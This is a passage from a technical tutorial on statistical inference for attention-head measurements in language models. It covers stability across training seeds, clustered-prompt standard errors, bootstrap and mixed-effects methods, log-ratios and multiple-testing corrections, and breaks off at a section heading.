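Trott could compare copies because a maximum over heads doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, whereas an average for "head 5.1" across copies does. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the parameters of heads 5.1 and 5.7 doesn't change the model's output. Training from scratch doesn't tie a particular function to a particular number either.

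Suppose layer 5 of every copy is like the layer in the earlier example, with one head at 0.60 and eleven at 0.05. The strong head's index is random, so across many copies the average for head 5.1 approaches the layer's mean of 0.096. The interval around that average becomes very narrow, although the average is uninformative. Fine-tuned versions of one model, by contrast, inherit the same heads, so the label "5.1" keeps its meaning as long as fine-tuning doesn't change the heads too much.

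In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads by their attention patterns. They trained 24 architectures with two, four or eight layers 50 times each from different seeds. They also trained two versions of GPT-2 small five times each, for a total of 1,210 models.

The procedure starts from one copy, the anchor, and runs 100 prompts through it and the other copies. Each head produces a table of attention weights for each prompt. To compare a head in the anchor with a head in another copy, the researchers write both tables as long lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity. For lists without negative numbers, this measure runs from 0, when the two have no nonzero entries in common, to 1, when they are proportional. They average the similarity over the prompts, keep the highest average among the heads in the same layer of the other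 copy, and then average these best scores over all the other copies:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A^{m}_{i}(p),\,A^{n}_{j}(p)\right)$$

Here A is a head's table written as a list, i is a head in the anchor m, j runs over the heads in the same layer of copy n, P is the set of prompts and N is the number of copies.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep models. Training with weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable and hardly changed prediction error. So variation between seeds depends partly on the training method, and an estimate from one method may not apply to another.

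Even dissimilar attention tables have a high cosine similarity, especially on short texts, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. The head from the first worked example, in which "sat" gives two thirds of its attention to "cat", has a similarity of 0.93 to a head that spreads its attention evenly over "The cat sat". Part of the agreement comes from the first row, where every head must give the first token a weight of 1. Two heads that both send most of their attention to an attention sink also score close to 1, however they distribute the rest.

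Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. The first row, where agreement is forced, also has less weight in a longer text, and this could explain some of the fall.

Taking the best match raises the score further. Suppose the similarity between unrelated heads is normally distributed with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. Even though none of the candidates is a true counterpart, the best of 8 independent candidates then scores 0.64 on average, the best of 16 scores 0.68, and the best of 64, the number of heads in the whole eight-layer model, scores 0.73. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, stability rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. The same effect may partly explain why the gap between their most and least stable layers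 was modestly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

The method also lets several heads in the anchor match the same head elsewhere. Requiring one-to-one matches would either lower the average or leave it unchanged. It's hard to tell how far 0.70 lies above chance without a baseline. A useful one is the best-match score for heads that can't correspond, such as those of an untrained network, with the same number of candidates. The drop from layer 1 to layer 5 is more informative because both layers have eight candidates and the same prompts, although the chance resemblance between heads can differ by layer.

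An interval for a stability score also has to account for the choice of anchor. With 50 copies, each head has 49 comparisons, all with the same anchor. A different anchor could shift all of them together, so they are not 49 independent observations.

### Claims about one model and claims about a class of models

Much interpretability research doesn't require retraining models with different seeds. If a company wants to know how much attention its deployed chatbot gives to a safety instruction, only that chatbot's parameters matter, because nobody uses the models that other seeds would produce. The uncertainty comes from variation in users' prompts, and an interval computed from a random sample of those prompts accounts for it. Likewise, the mean of 0.563 for attention to the first token in GPT-2 small describes one model, so its interval doesn't need to include variation between training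 seeds.

Sometimes the prompts need no sampling either. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where performance on those exact questions matters. If the chatbot always runs with one fixed instruction, its wording is part of the estimand, and using paraphrases would estimate a different quantity.

Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter for researchers who only want to describe individual models, but argues that most of the field wants to do more. Researchers who write about circuits usually want to explain how language models work in general. Trott also considers the objection that automated tools may soon analyse each new model from scratch, which would make generalising less necessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, if only to make sense of the results.

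Results from older networks show that a single trained copy can represent its class poorly. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained small text classifiers with ten seeds each. In one example, two copies classified the sentiment of a text correctly and with high confidence but attended to completely different words. On average, 40–60% of the most important units in an interpretation differed between seeds. The classifiers were not transformers with many numbered heads, so mismatched head labels can't explain the disagreement.

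Retraining broadens a claim only to the kinds of models that were retrained. Nine copies of Pythia-14M represent what happens when someone trains that architecture on that data again, not transformers in general. Trott points out that existing models aren't a representative sample of transformers either, because research and commercial interests decide which ones people build. Extending a result from Pythia to another family of models requires measurements in that family, even if the interval across Pythia's seeds is narrow.

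## Calculating the interval

Suppose a researcher measures a head's attention to the previous token on 200 independently drawn prompts, at 30 positions in each. The 6,000 attention weights have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. (In the earlier example with 400 prompts, 0.10 was the standard deviation of prompt means, not individual weights.) Dividing 0.10 by √6,000 gives a standard error of 0.0013, and so a 95% interval of 0.30 ± 0.0025. This calculation treats every position as an independent observation, which makes the interval about three times too narrow.

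### Positions from the same prompt

Positions in one text share a topic, a style and much of their context, so the model's internal states at those positions tend to be similar. One interpretability researcher demonstrated this with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model answered 50 exam questions, and the researcher recorded the residual stream vector at layer 10 for every token, over 10,000 in total. A simple classifier trained on some of the tokens identified which of the 50 responses each remaining token came from with over 90% accuracy, compared with about 2% for guessing. The researcher suspected an error because the accuracy was so high, but another type of classifier still reached 65%.

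A residual stream vector contains far more information than a single attention weight, so these accuracies don't indicate how similar one head's weights are within a prompt. The usual measure of that similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance between prompts. In the example, the total variance of 0.0100 consists of 0.0030 between prompts and 0.0070 within them, so ρ is 0.3. To estimate ρ, the researcher calculates the variance of the 200 prompt means, 0.00323, and subtracts 0.0070/30, the part that comes from averaging only 30 positions per prompt, which leaves 0.0030 as the variance between prompts.

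With m positions in every prompt, the variance of the overall mean is larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.3 = 9.7$$

The standard error grows by a factor of √9.7, or 3.1, to 0.0040, and the interval becomes 0.30 ± 0.008. The 6,000 positions carry about as much information as 620 independent ones. An interval of ±0.0025 would contain the estimand in only about 47% of repeated studies.

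Even a small correlation matters when prompts are long. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that the extra term grows with the number of observations per group. With 1,000 positions per prompt and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is about 21.

The correlation within groups differs widely between datasets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared naive and corrected standard errors for language models' scores on three tests with related questions. The corrected errors were 3.05 times as large as the naive ones for questions about shared passages in one reading test, 1.10 times in another, and 1.88 times for maths problems translated into several languages. Given the average group sizes, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. These correlations are for test scores, so a study of attention has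 to estimate its own, probably separately for each head.

Measuring more positions in the same prompts barely improves precision. If ρ stays at 0.3, using 300 positions per prompt instead of 30 narrows the interval from ±0.0079 to ±0.0077. Using 2,000 prompts instead of 200, still with 30 positions each, narrows it to ±0.0025.

The design effect formula assumes that every pair of positions in a prompt is equally correlated. Neighbouring tokens are often more alike than distant ones, so a ρ estimated from 30 adjacent positions may be too high for 300 positions. The design effect is therefore more useful for planning a study than for calculating the final interval.

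### The t-interval on prompt means

The simplest way to deal with clustered data is to reduce each prompt to one number:

1. Average the 30 weights within each prompt, which leaves 200 values.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of these values, here 0.057.
3. Divide by √200 to get the standard error, 0.0040.
4. Multiply by 1.972, the t multiplier for 200 observations, to get ±0.0079.

The interval runs from 0.292 to 0.308. It allows for any correlation within prompts because the calculation uses only the prompt means. If the model generates several answers to each prompt, the researcher averages over those answers too. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent.

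The method assumes that the prompts are independent and that the mean of 200 values follows a roughly normal distribution. The central limit theorem guarantees the second assumption for large enough samples. Miller recommends intervals based on the theorem for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this for thousands of questions but argue that the intervals are too narrow for fewer than a few hundred.

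Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulating right-or-wrong scores for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. If a model answered every question correctly, the estimated standard error was zero, so the interval was a single point.

Both papers concern evaluation scores. The normal approximation is usually more accurate for prompt means of attention than for scores that can only be 0 or 1. It is very accurate if the 200 means form a single hump around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.057. The warning applies more directly to a head that is nearly inactive on most prompts and very active on a few.

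### Cluster-robust standard errors

Averaging within prompts first gives every prompt equal weight. For a mean that gives every position equal weight, the cluster-robust standard error is the usual choice. With G prompts and N positions in total, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(A_{gi}-\bar{A})\Big)^2}$$

For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the overall mean from every weight, adds up the differences, and squares the total. The square is large if the weights in a prompt are all above the mean, but if the weights are unrelated, the differences largely cancel. Miller's formula is the same except that it omits the factor G/(G − 1), a small-sample correction. MacKinnon and colleagues include this correction in the version they describe as the most widely used.

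When every prompt has 30 positions, the formula gives 0.0040, the same as the prompt means. When prompts vary in length, the results differ because the two methods estimate different means. Very unequal lengths are also a problem. If one prompt supplies half of all positions, it determines half of the result, and the data contain no other prompt of that size from which to estimate how much such prompts vary.

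An alternative that MacKinnon and colleagues describe as typically more reliable is the jackknife. The researcher recalculates the mean 200 times, leaving out a different prompt each time, and derives the standard error from how much the result changes:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{jack}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar{A}_{(-g)}-\bar{A}\right)^2}$$

Here the mean with the subscript (−g) leaves out prompt g. A large change after removing one prompt also shows that the result depends heavily on that prompt.

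All these methods assume that clusters are independent, but prompts may not be, because interpretability researchers often write them by filling in a few sentence templates with different names or objects. If the 200 prompts came from ten templates, with 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2 between prompt means from the same template, the design effect on the prompt means would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The standard error would rise from 0.0040 to 0.0088. With the ten templates as clusters, the t multiplier is 2.262, so the interval would be ±0.020.

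Researchers should therefore cluster by whatever they would redraw in a new study. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives an example where apparent clusters arose from the sampling plan. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in a maths test changed from sample to sample, the design effect predicted the extra variation well. When Qiu fixed the mix, the extra variation disappeared, and intervals that ignored the groups covered the true score 99% of the time. Likewise, if an attention study always uses 100 prose prompts and 100 code prompts, the difference between prose and code is a fixed part of the design, so the researcher should calculate the variance within each type and combine the two.

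### The cluster bootstrap

For clustered data, the bootstrap has to redraw whole prompts:

1. Draw 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200, keeping all 30 positions of each.
2. Calculate the mean attention in this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the 10,000 means.

The result is the percentile interval, about 0.292 to 0.308 in the example. Redrawing individual positions instead of prompts would give the incorrect ±0.0025 again.

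*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use, more than older guidance did, so that two people analysing the same data get practically the same interval. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population, so its standard error for a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The difference is negligible for 200 prompts, but the standard error is 11% too small for five units and 29% too small for two.

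Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain mean because the formula serves the same purpose. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of attention between two prompt segments or the highest mean attention among a layer's heads. It fails for the largest single value in a sample, such as the highest weight a head gives on any prompt.

Qiu measured how badly the cluster bootstrap performs with few clusters by repeatedly drawing samples from real evaluation results and counting how often nominal 95% intervals contained the score for the full set. One test used samples of 100 maths problems built from templates, and the other used samples of 40 programming tasks from different software repositories.

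| Clusters in the sample | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% |
| 20 templates | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 82% |
| 2 repositories | 53% |
| 1 repository | 0% |

With one repository, every resample contains the same cluster, so the method can't measure variation between clusters. Ignoring the clusters was even worse for the ten templates, where the naive intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time.

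Qiu estimates the correlation from a pilot study or earlier results, then multiplies the naive interval's width by the square root of the resulting design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average score on one attempt per problem, but worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu stresses that the correlation is specific to a particular combination of model and test. An attention study could do the same, provided the correlation comes from the same head and similar prompts.

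MacKinnon and colleagues recommend another option, the wild cluster bootstrap, for most regressions on clustered data. It keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of each cluster's deviations from the fitted values. This often works better than redrawing clusters, but five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, too few for a dependable 95% interval.

### Bounded and skewed weights

An attention weight can't be below 0 or above 1, but the t-interval doesn't account for these limits. This matters when the mean is close to a limit and a few prompts contribute most of it, but makes no difference for an interval like 0.30 ± 0.008.

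Suppose the same researcher measures how much the head attends to a negation such as "not". On 2 of 40 prompts the head gives it 0.20 of its attention, and on the other 38 almost none. The mean is 0.010 and the standard error is 0.007, so the t-interval runs from −0.004 to 0.024, although attention cannot be negative. The checklist for authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), includes a warning against symmetric error bars that extend into impossible values.

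Cutting the interval off at zero would remove the negative values without fixing their cause. If the head attends to the negation on 5% of all prompts, a sample of 40 will contain no such prompt 13% of the time. In those samples, the measured weights and the estimated standard error are all close to zero, so the t-interval misses the true mean. It therefore contains the true mean only about 87% of the time. The percentile bootstrap stays between 0 and 1 but fails in the same samples, because it can only redraw prompts already in the sample.

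| Method | 95% interval for the mean of 0.010 |
|---|---|
| t-interval | −0.004 to 0.024 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0.025 |
| Logit of the mean | 0.002 to 0.040 |
| Wilson interval for the share of prompts, times 0.20 | 0.003 to 0.033 |
| Hoeffding interval | 0 to 0.225 |

The logit method calculates the interval on the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The logit of a mean p is log(p/(1 − p)), and its standard error is approximately the standard error of p divided by p(1 − p). The researcher builds a symmetric interval around the logit and converts its endpoints back to the original scale. The converted endpoints always lie between 0 and 1, and for small means the interval extends further above the mean than below it. For the 0.30 example, the result differs from the t-interval only in the fourth decimal place.

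Averaging should come before the logit transform. Weights of 0.02 and 0.58 on two prompts have a mean of 0.30, but averaging their logits and converting back gives 0.14. That is a different estimand, and weights near zero strongly influence it, even though a change from 0.001 to 0.0001 hardly affects the model's behaviour. A weight that the computer has rounded to zero has no finite logit.

The choice of scale can also change a conclusion. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives a medical example in which a symmetric interval for a ratio of two risks includes 1, meaning no difference, while the interval calculated from the ratio's logarithm excludes it. Percentile intervals don't have this problem, because their endpoints on the logit scale are the logits of the original endpoints.

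Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods, for small samples of right-or-wrong scores. It fits the negation example because the head has only two states and its weight in the active state is assumed to be 0.20. Most attention data take more than two values. For the mean of 0.30 over 200 prompts, a formula for proportions would give ±0.064, which is eight times too wide because the formula is meant for scores of 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution for the unknown accuracy. In their simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The published model is also for right-or-wrong scores, so attention weights would need a different one.

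Some methods guarantee at least 95% coverage for any independent data between 0 and 1, without assuming a normal distribution. Perhaps the best known is based on Hoeffding's inequality, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval:

$$\bar{A} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 200 prompt means, this gives ±0.096, twelve times as wide as the t-interval, because the formula assumes the largest possible spread instead of using the observed one. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive narrower intervals that adapt to the observed spread. In very large samples, the half-width of one of them approaches σ√(2 log(2/α))/√n, only 39% more than that of the normal interval. For the example's standard deviation of 0.057, this would be ±0.011, but 200 prompts are too few to reach it. With the paper's suggested settings, the interval is still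 around ±0.03 or ±0.04.

One way to calculate a narrow interval is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each prompt's value will be above or below a candidate mean m. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so any m at which the money reaches 20 can be excluded with 95% confidence. For example, suppose the candidate is 0.20 and the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + (value − 0.20) after each prompt. If the prompt values stay close to 0.30, the money grows by about 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 prompts. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that these intervals have no closed formula, so a computer has to test the candidates numerically.

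The guarantee still requires independent observations with a common mean, so treating 6,000 correlated positions as independent would invalidate these intervals too. In practice, the t-interval is adequate for 200 prompt means whose distribution has a single peak. A guaranteed interval is a useful check for small or very skewed samples.

### Resampling seeds and prompts together

All the intervals so far describe one trained model. Now suppose the researcher trains the model five times from different seeds, identifies the corresponding head in each copy, and runs all the copies on the same 200 prompts. The five means average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Treating each copy as one observation gives

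$$0.30 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.04}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.30 \pm 0.05$$

This interval is six times as wide as the one for a single model and twenty times as wide as the one based on the number of positions. It leaves out the error that all five copies share because they were given the same prompts. Shared error contributes a standard error of at most 0.004, so including it would raise the total standard error from 0.0179 to at most 0.0183.

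When neither source is negligible, researchers can use the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced together with their 25 copies of BERT. For attention, the data form a table of prompt means with 200 rows, one per prompt, and five columns, one per seed. The procedure is:

1. Draw 200 rows with replacement.
2. Separately draw five columns with replacement.
3. Average all the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet, counting repeated rows and columns each time they occur.
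4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the percentiles.

Every prompt must run through every copy. If each copy also has several fine-tuned versions, the method averages over those within each resample.

Sellam and colleagues show that resampling only one of the two sources can make the evidence look stronger. They compared two ways of using altered training text to reduce gender bias in BERT, with 25 copies of the model for each and test sentences about 60 occupations. Resampling both copies and occupations gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to establish a difference. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling only the copies gave 0.005, which could appear to be strong evidence, but that analysis treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest.

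The mathematical justification for the Multi-Bootstrap requires large numbers of both seeds and examples. With five seeds, it has the bootstrap's small-sample bias and lacks the t-interval's larger multiplier, so in the example it would give roughly ±0.032 instead of ±0.05. With two seeds, a resample contains the first copy twice, the second copy twice, or one of each. Apart from variation due to prompts, the 95% interval then runs from one copy's mean to the other's. If the means are distributed symmetrically across seeds, that interval contains the true mean only half the time.

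### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates all the sources of variation at once. For the weight at position i of prompt p in the copy with seed s, it assumes

$$A_{spi} = \mu + u_s + v_p + w_{sp} + e_{spi}$$

The fixed effect μ is the mean attention that the researcher wants to estimate. The other terms are random effects, one for each source of variation described earlier: the seed (u), the prompt (v), their interaction (w) and differences within a prompt (e), here between positions. Statistical software estimates the variance of each. For five seeds, 200 prompts and 30 positions, the squared standard error of μ is

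$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{5} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{200} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{1{,}000} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{30{,}000}$$

The seed term accounts for most of the variance here, as in the earlier example, so adding copies would narrow the interval far more than adding prompts. With a single copy and equal numbers of positions, the statistical model gives the same 0.0040 as the prompt means. It is more useful when the data are uneven or the researcher wants to include other variables, such as text length.

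But the model relies on more assumptions. The standard version assumes that each random effect is normally distributed and that every pair of positions within a prompt is equally correlated. A head that switches between an active and an inactive state violates the first assumption, and neighbouring tokens often violate the second. The model also has to include every relevant grouping. If the researcher leaves out the prompt effects, the software treats the positions within each copy as independent.

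A more basic problem is having too few seeds to estimate the variance between them. According to *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, a random effect needs at least five groups (here, seeds) for a robust estimate of its variance. With fewer, the estimate can be zero even when the seeds differ. The interval then reflects only prompts and positions, and would be ±0.008 or less in the example.

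Ecologists often have only a few sites or populations and have studied this problem in detail. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, examined grouping variables with two to eight levels because the variance estimate can be imprecise with so few. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, however, found in simulated data that having few groups had little influence on the estimates of fixed effects or their uncertainty, at least in the case tested.

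That result applies better to comparisons within copies than to an average across copies. A researcher testing whether a head attends more to the instruction than to the document can measure both in every copy and take the difference, which cancels anything that raises or lowers them equally. Those shifts don't cancel in an overall mean, whose standard error depends directly on the variance between seeds.

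Researchers can instead treat the seeds as fixed effects, which gives each copy its own mean and estimates no variance between copies. The resulting interval describes only the average of those five copies, not copies with other seeds.

### What two to five seeds can support

The t-interval on seed means remains valid for very small samples if the means are normally distributed across seeds, but it becomes extremely wide. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the intervals are:

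| Seeds | t multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 0.30 ± 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.303 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.182 | 0.30 ± 0.064 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 0.30 ± 0.050 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.30 ± 0.029 |

With two seeds, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66. Calculating it from the logits of the two means removes the negative values but still gives 0.07 to 0.70. Adding a third seed narrows the interval far more than adding any later one, mainly because the multiplier falls steeply. Using the normal multiplier of 1.96 for five seeds would give ±0.035, but intervals calculated this way contain the true mean only 88% of the time.

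The standard deviation is also uncertain. If five seed means have a standard deviation of 0.04, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.024 to 0.115. Close agreement among five seeds therefore doesn't show that a head is stable across training runs. With two seeds and the same standard deviation, the upper limit is greater than 1. Attention weights can't vary that much, so the interval effectively has no upper limit.

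Five seeds are also too few to confirm that the means are normally distributed. If the means fall into two groups, as in the earlier example of a head that develops in different layers, all five might come from the same group. Hoeffding's interval doesn't rely on normality, but for five seeds it runs from 0 to 0.91. The range from the lowest to the highest of the five seed means is more informative. It contains the median across seeds in 94% of repeated studies, whatever the shape of the distribution. This falls to 75% for three seeds and 50% for two.

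Sometimes a paper claims only that a pattern appears reliably, for example that the head's attention exceeds 0.20 in most copies. If all five copies pass that threshold, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of copies would. The figure is 37% for three out of three and 22% for two out of two. A single exception disproves a claim about every copy, so even a second seed is worth training when a paper makes such a claim.

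## Comparing many heads or prompt parts

Separate confidence intervals aren't enough to compare the mean attention of two heads, or the mean attention to an instruction and to a document, because they don't account for how the two quantities vary together.

### Paired differences

Suppose heads A and B process the same 200 prompts. Their mean attention to the previous token is 0.30 and 0.29, and the prompt means of each head have a standard deviation of 0.057. The 95% intervals, 0.292 to 0.308 and 0.282 to 0.298, overlap. But a prompt that raises one head's attention may also raise the other's. The researcher can remove this shared variation by subtracting B's value from A's on every prompt and calculating an ordinary t-interval for the 200 differences. Their variance is

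$$s_D^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

where r is the correlation between the two heads across prompts. If r is 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.025, and the interval for the mean difference is 0.010 ± 0.004, which clearly excludes zero. If r is 0, the interval is 0.010 ± 0.011, which includes zero. The two separate intervals look the same in both cases.

Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor guide to whether two means differ, even when the means are independent. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the means are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 is enough for the interval of the difference to exclude zero. In a single planned comparison, if the intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference always excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two means' standard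 errors.

Prompt segments differ from heads because their attention shares must sum to one. When two segments make up the whole prompt, checking whether their intervals overlap gives the same result as testing their difference directly, because the instruction receives more attention than the document exactly when its share exceeds one half. With more segments, each segment's covariances with the others add up to minus its own variance, so at least one is negative. If all segments vary equally and are equally correlated, the correlation is −0.5 for three segments and −0.11 for ten. Taking the difference between two segments within each prompt accounts for these correlations.

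Rivière and Trott used paired differences to test whether heads attend to a disambiguating word, such as "marinated" before "lamb", more than they usually attend to the previous token. For each sentence, they subtracted the head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the disambiguating word. In Pythia-410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed a paired t-test after correction for multiple tests. A head that always attends to the previous token would have a high mean on the disambiguating word but a difference close to zero.

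### Log-ratios

The difference between two prompt parts' shares of attention shrinks when the attention sink grows, even if the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose the sink takes 0.50 of the attention, the instruction 0.30 and the document 0.20. If the sink grows to 0.90 and the other two keep their proportions, the difference between them falls from 0.10 to 0.02, but the natural logarithm of their ratio stays at 0.41.

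Statisticians use the term "compositional data" for shares of a whole. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) describes two problems with analysing such shares directly: spurious correlations, and results that depend on which components the analysis includes. The standard remedy, which John Aitchison developed, is to analyse log-ratios.

Log-ratios suit attention particularly well. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, notes that the logarithm of an attention weight equals the token's score minus a constant for the whole row. The constant cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another:

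$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = z_{ij} - z_{ik}$$

Here z is the scaled score before the softmax. In "The cat sat", the scores at "sat" were 2 for "cat" and 1 for "The", so the log-ratio of their weights is 1. For longer segments, the researcher can sum each segment's weights within a row before taking the ratio.

To compare two segments over many prompts, the researcher calculates one log-ratio per prompt, then a t-interval for the mean log-ratio. A result of 0.41 ± 0.10 converts back to a ratio of 1.5, with an interval from about 1.4 to 1.7.

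The mean log-ratio is a different estimand from the difference in mean attention, and the two can have opposite signs. If the instruction and the document receive 0.60 and 0.30 on one prompt and 0.01 and 0.04 on another, the instruction has the higher mean, 0.305 against 0.17. But the mean log-ratio of instruction to document is −0.35, because the second prompt counts as much as the first even though both segments receive almost no attention there.

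Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show how much the treatment of the sink can matter when researchers compare heads. They give an example with three heads:

| Head | Sink | Token a | Token b | log(a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 |

With the sink included, head p is more similar to r (cosine similarity 0.996) than to q (0.969). Without the sink, p and q are identical after rescaling, and the similarity between p and r falls to 0.47. Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 triples of heads from each of ten trained models. Dropping the sink changed which head was closer in 17–47% of comparisons, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

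They propose a distance based on log-ratios that separates the two questions. Its square is the sum of two parts, one for the sink's share and one for how the remaining attention is divided. The distance between p and q comes entirely from the first part, and the distance between p and r comes entirely from the second.

Neither the sink's share nor the log-ratio of the other components is always more useful. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads rated most redundant, using either a measure that ignores the sink or a conventional one that includes it. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 15 to 64 with the measure that ignores the sink and to 2,094 with the conventional one. In Pythia-1.4B, the conventional measure did better, with a perplexity of 33 against 378. These results are another reason to report the sink's share alongside the log-ratio.

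Like logits, log-ratios give very small weights a lot of influence and are undefined for weights of zero. In Pythia-70M, the sink's share was 0.08 with ordinary averaging but 0.43 when Papamichalis and Ruane averaged logarithms and converted back. They avoided the zeros that masking creates by comparing only tokens visible from every query position they used, and they replaced zeros from rounding with one millionth. Using a value ten times larger or smaller didn't change how many verdicts flipped.

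### Testing every head

Suppose a researcher tests, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, whether rewording the instruction changes how much attention the head pays to it. If the rewording affects no head, tests at the 5% level will still produce 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each head needs a p-value below 0.00035, which corresponds to an effect of about 3.6 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the heads are correlated. With a standard error of 0.0040, the interval for each head widens from ±0.008 to ±0.015. Comparing every pair of heads would involve 10,296 tests but raise the required effect only to about 4.6 standard errors.

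Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Xue and colleagues used it to test whether a letter's influence on the model's answer changed between early and late games at each of 20 positions. Only the last position passed. The confidence intervals they saved for individual positions don't include the correction, so an interval could exclude zero at a position that fails the corrected test.

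Researchers who are looking for candidates to study further may accept a few false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for such exploratory work. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the reported effects:

1. Sort the 144 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/144.
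3. Report the heads with the k smallest p-values.

If 30 heads pass, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.0104, thirty times the Bonferroni limit. About one or two of the 30 may be false positives, but the procedure doesn't identify which. The procedure's guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. With 144 heads, a stricter version that holds under any dependence divides the limits by about 5.6.

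With enough data, even tiny effects remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, so a report on many heads should include the size of each effect. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) counted a head as specialised if it passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and its score rose by more than 0.1. The procedure alone kept most of the heads, but adding the second condition left only a small minority. According to the same paper, heads within a training run share their inputs and data order, so the procedure's condition on dependence between tests is an assumption.

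The bootstrap can produce intervals that hold for all heads simultaneously:

1. Draw 200 prompts with replacement and use the same draw for every head.
2. For each head, divide the distance between its new mean and its original mean by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 144 results.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and find the value c that 95% of these maxima stay below.
5. Report each head's mean ± c standard errors.

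The value of c is about 3.6, as with Bonferroni, if the heads vary independently, and close to 2 if they all rise and fall together. The method is therefore most useful when heads are strongly correlated. It is less reliable for heads that are active on only a few prompts, because the largest of 144 values depends on the tails of the distributions.

### Choosing the head with the highest mean

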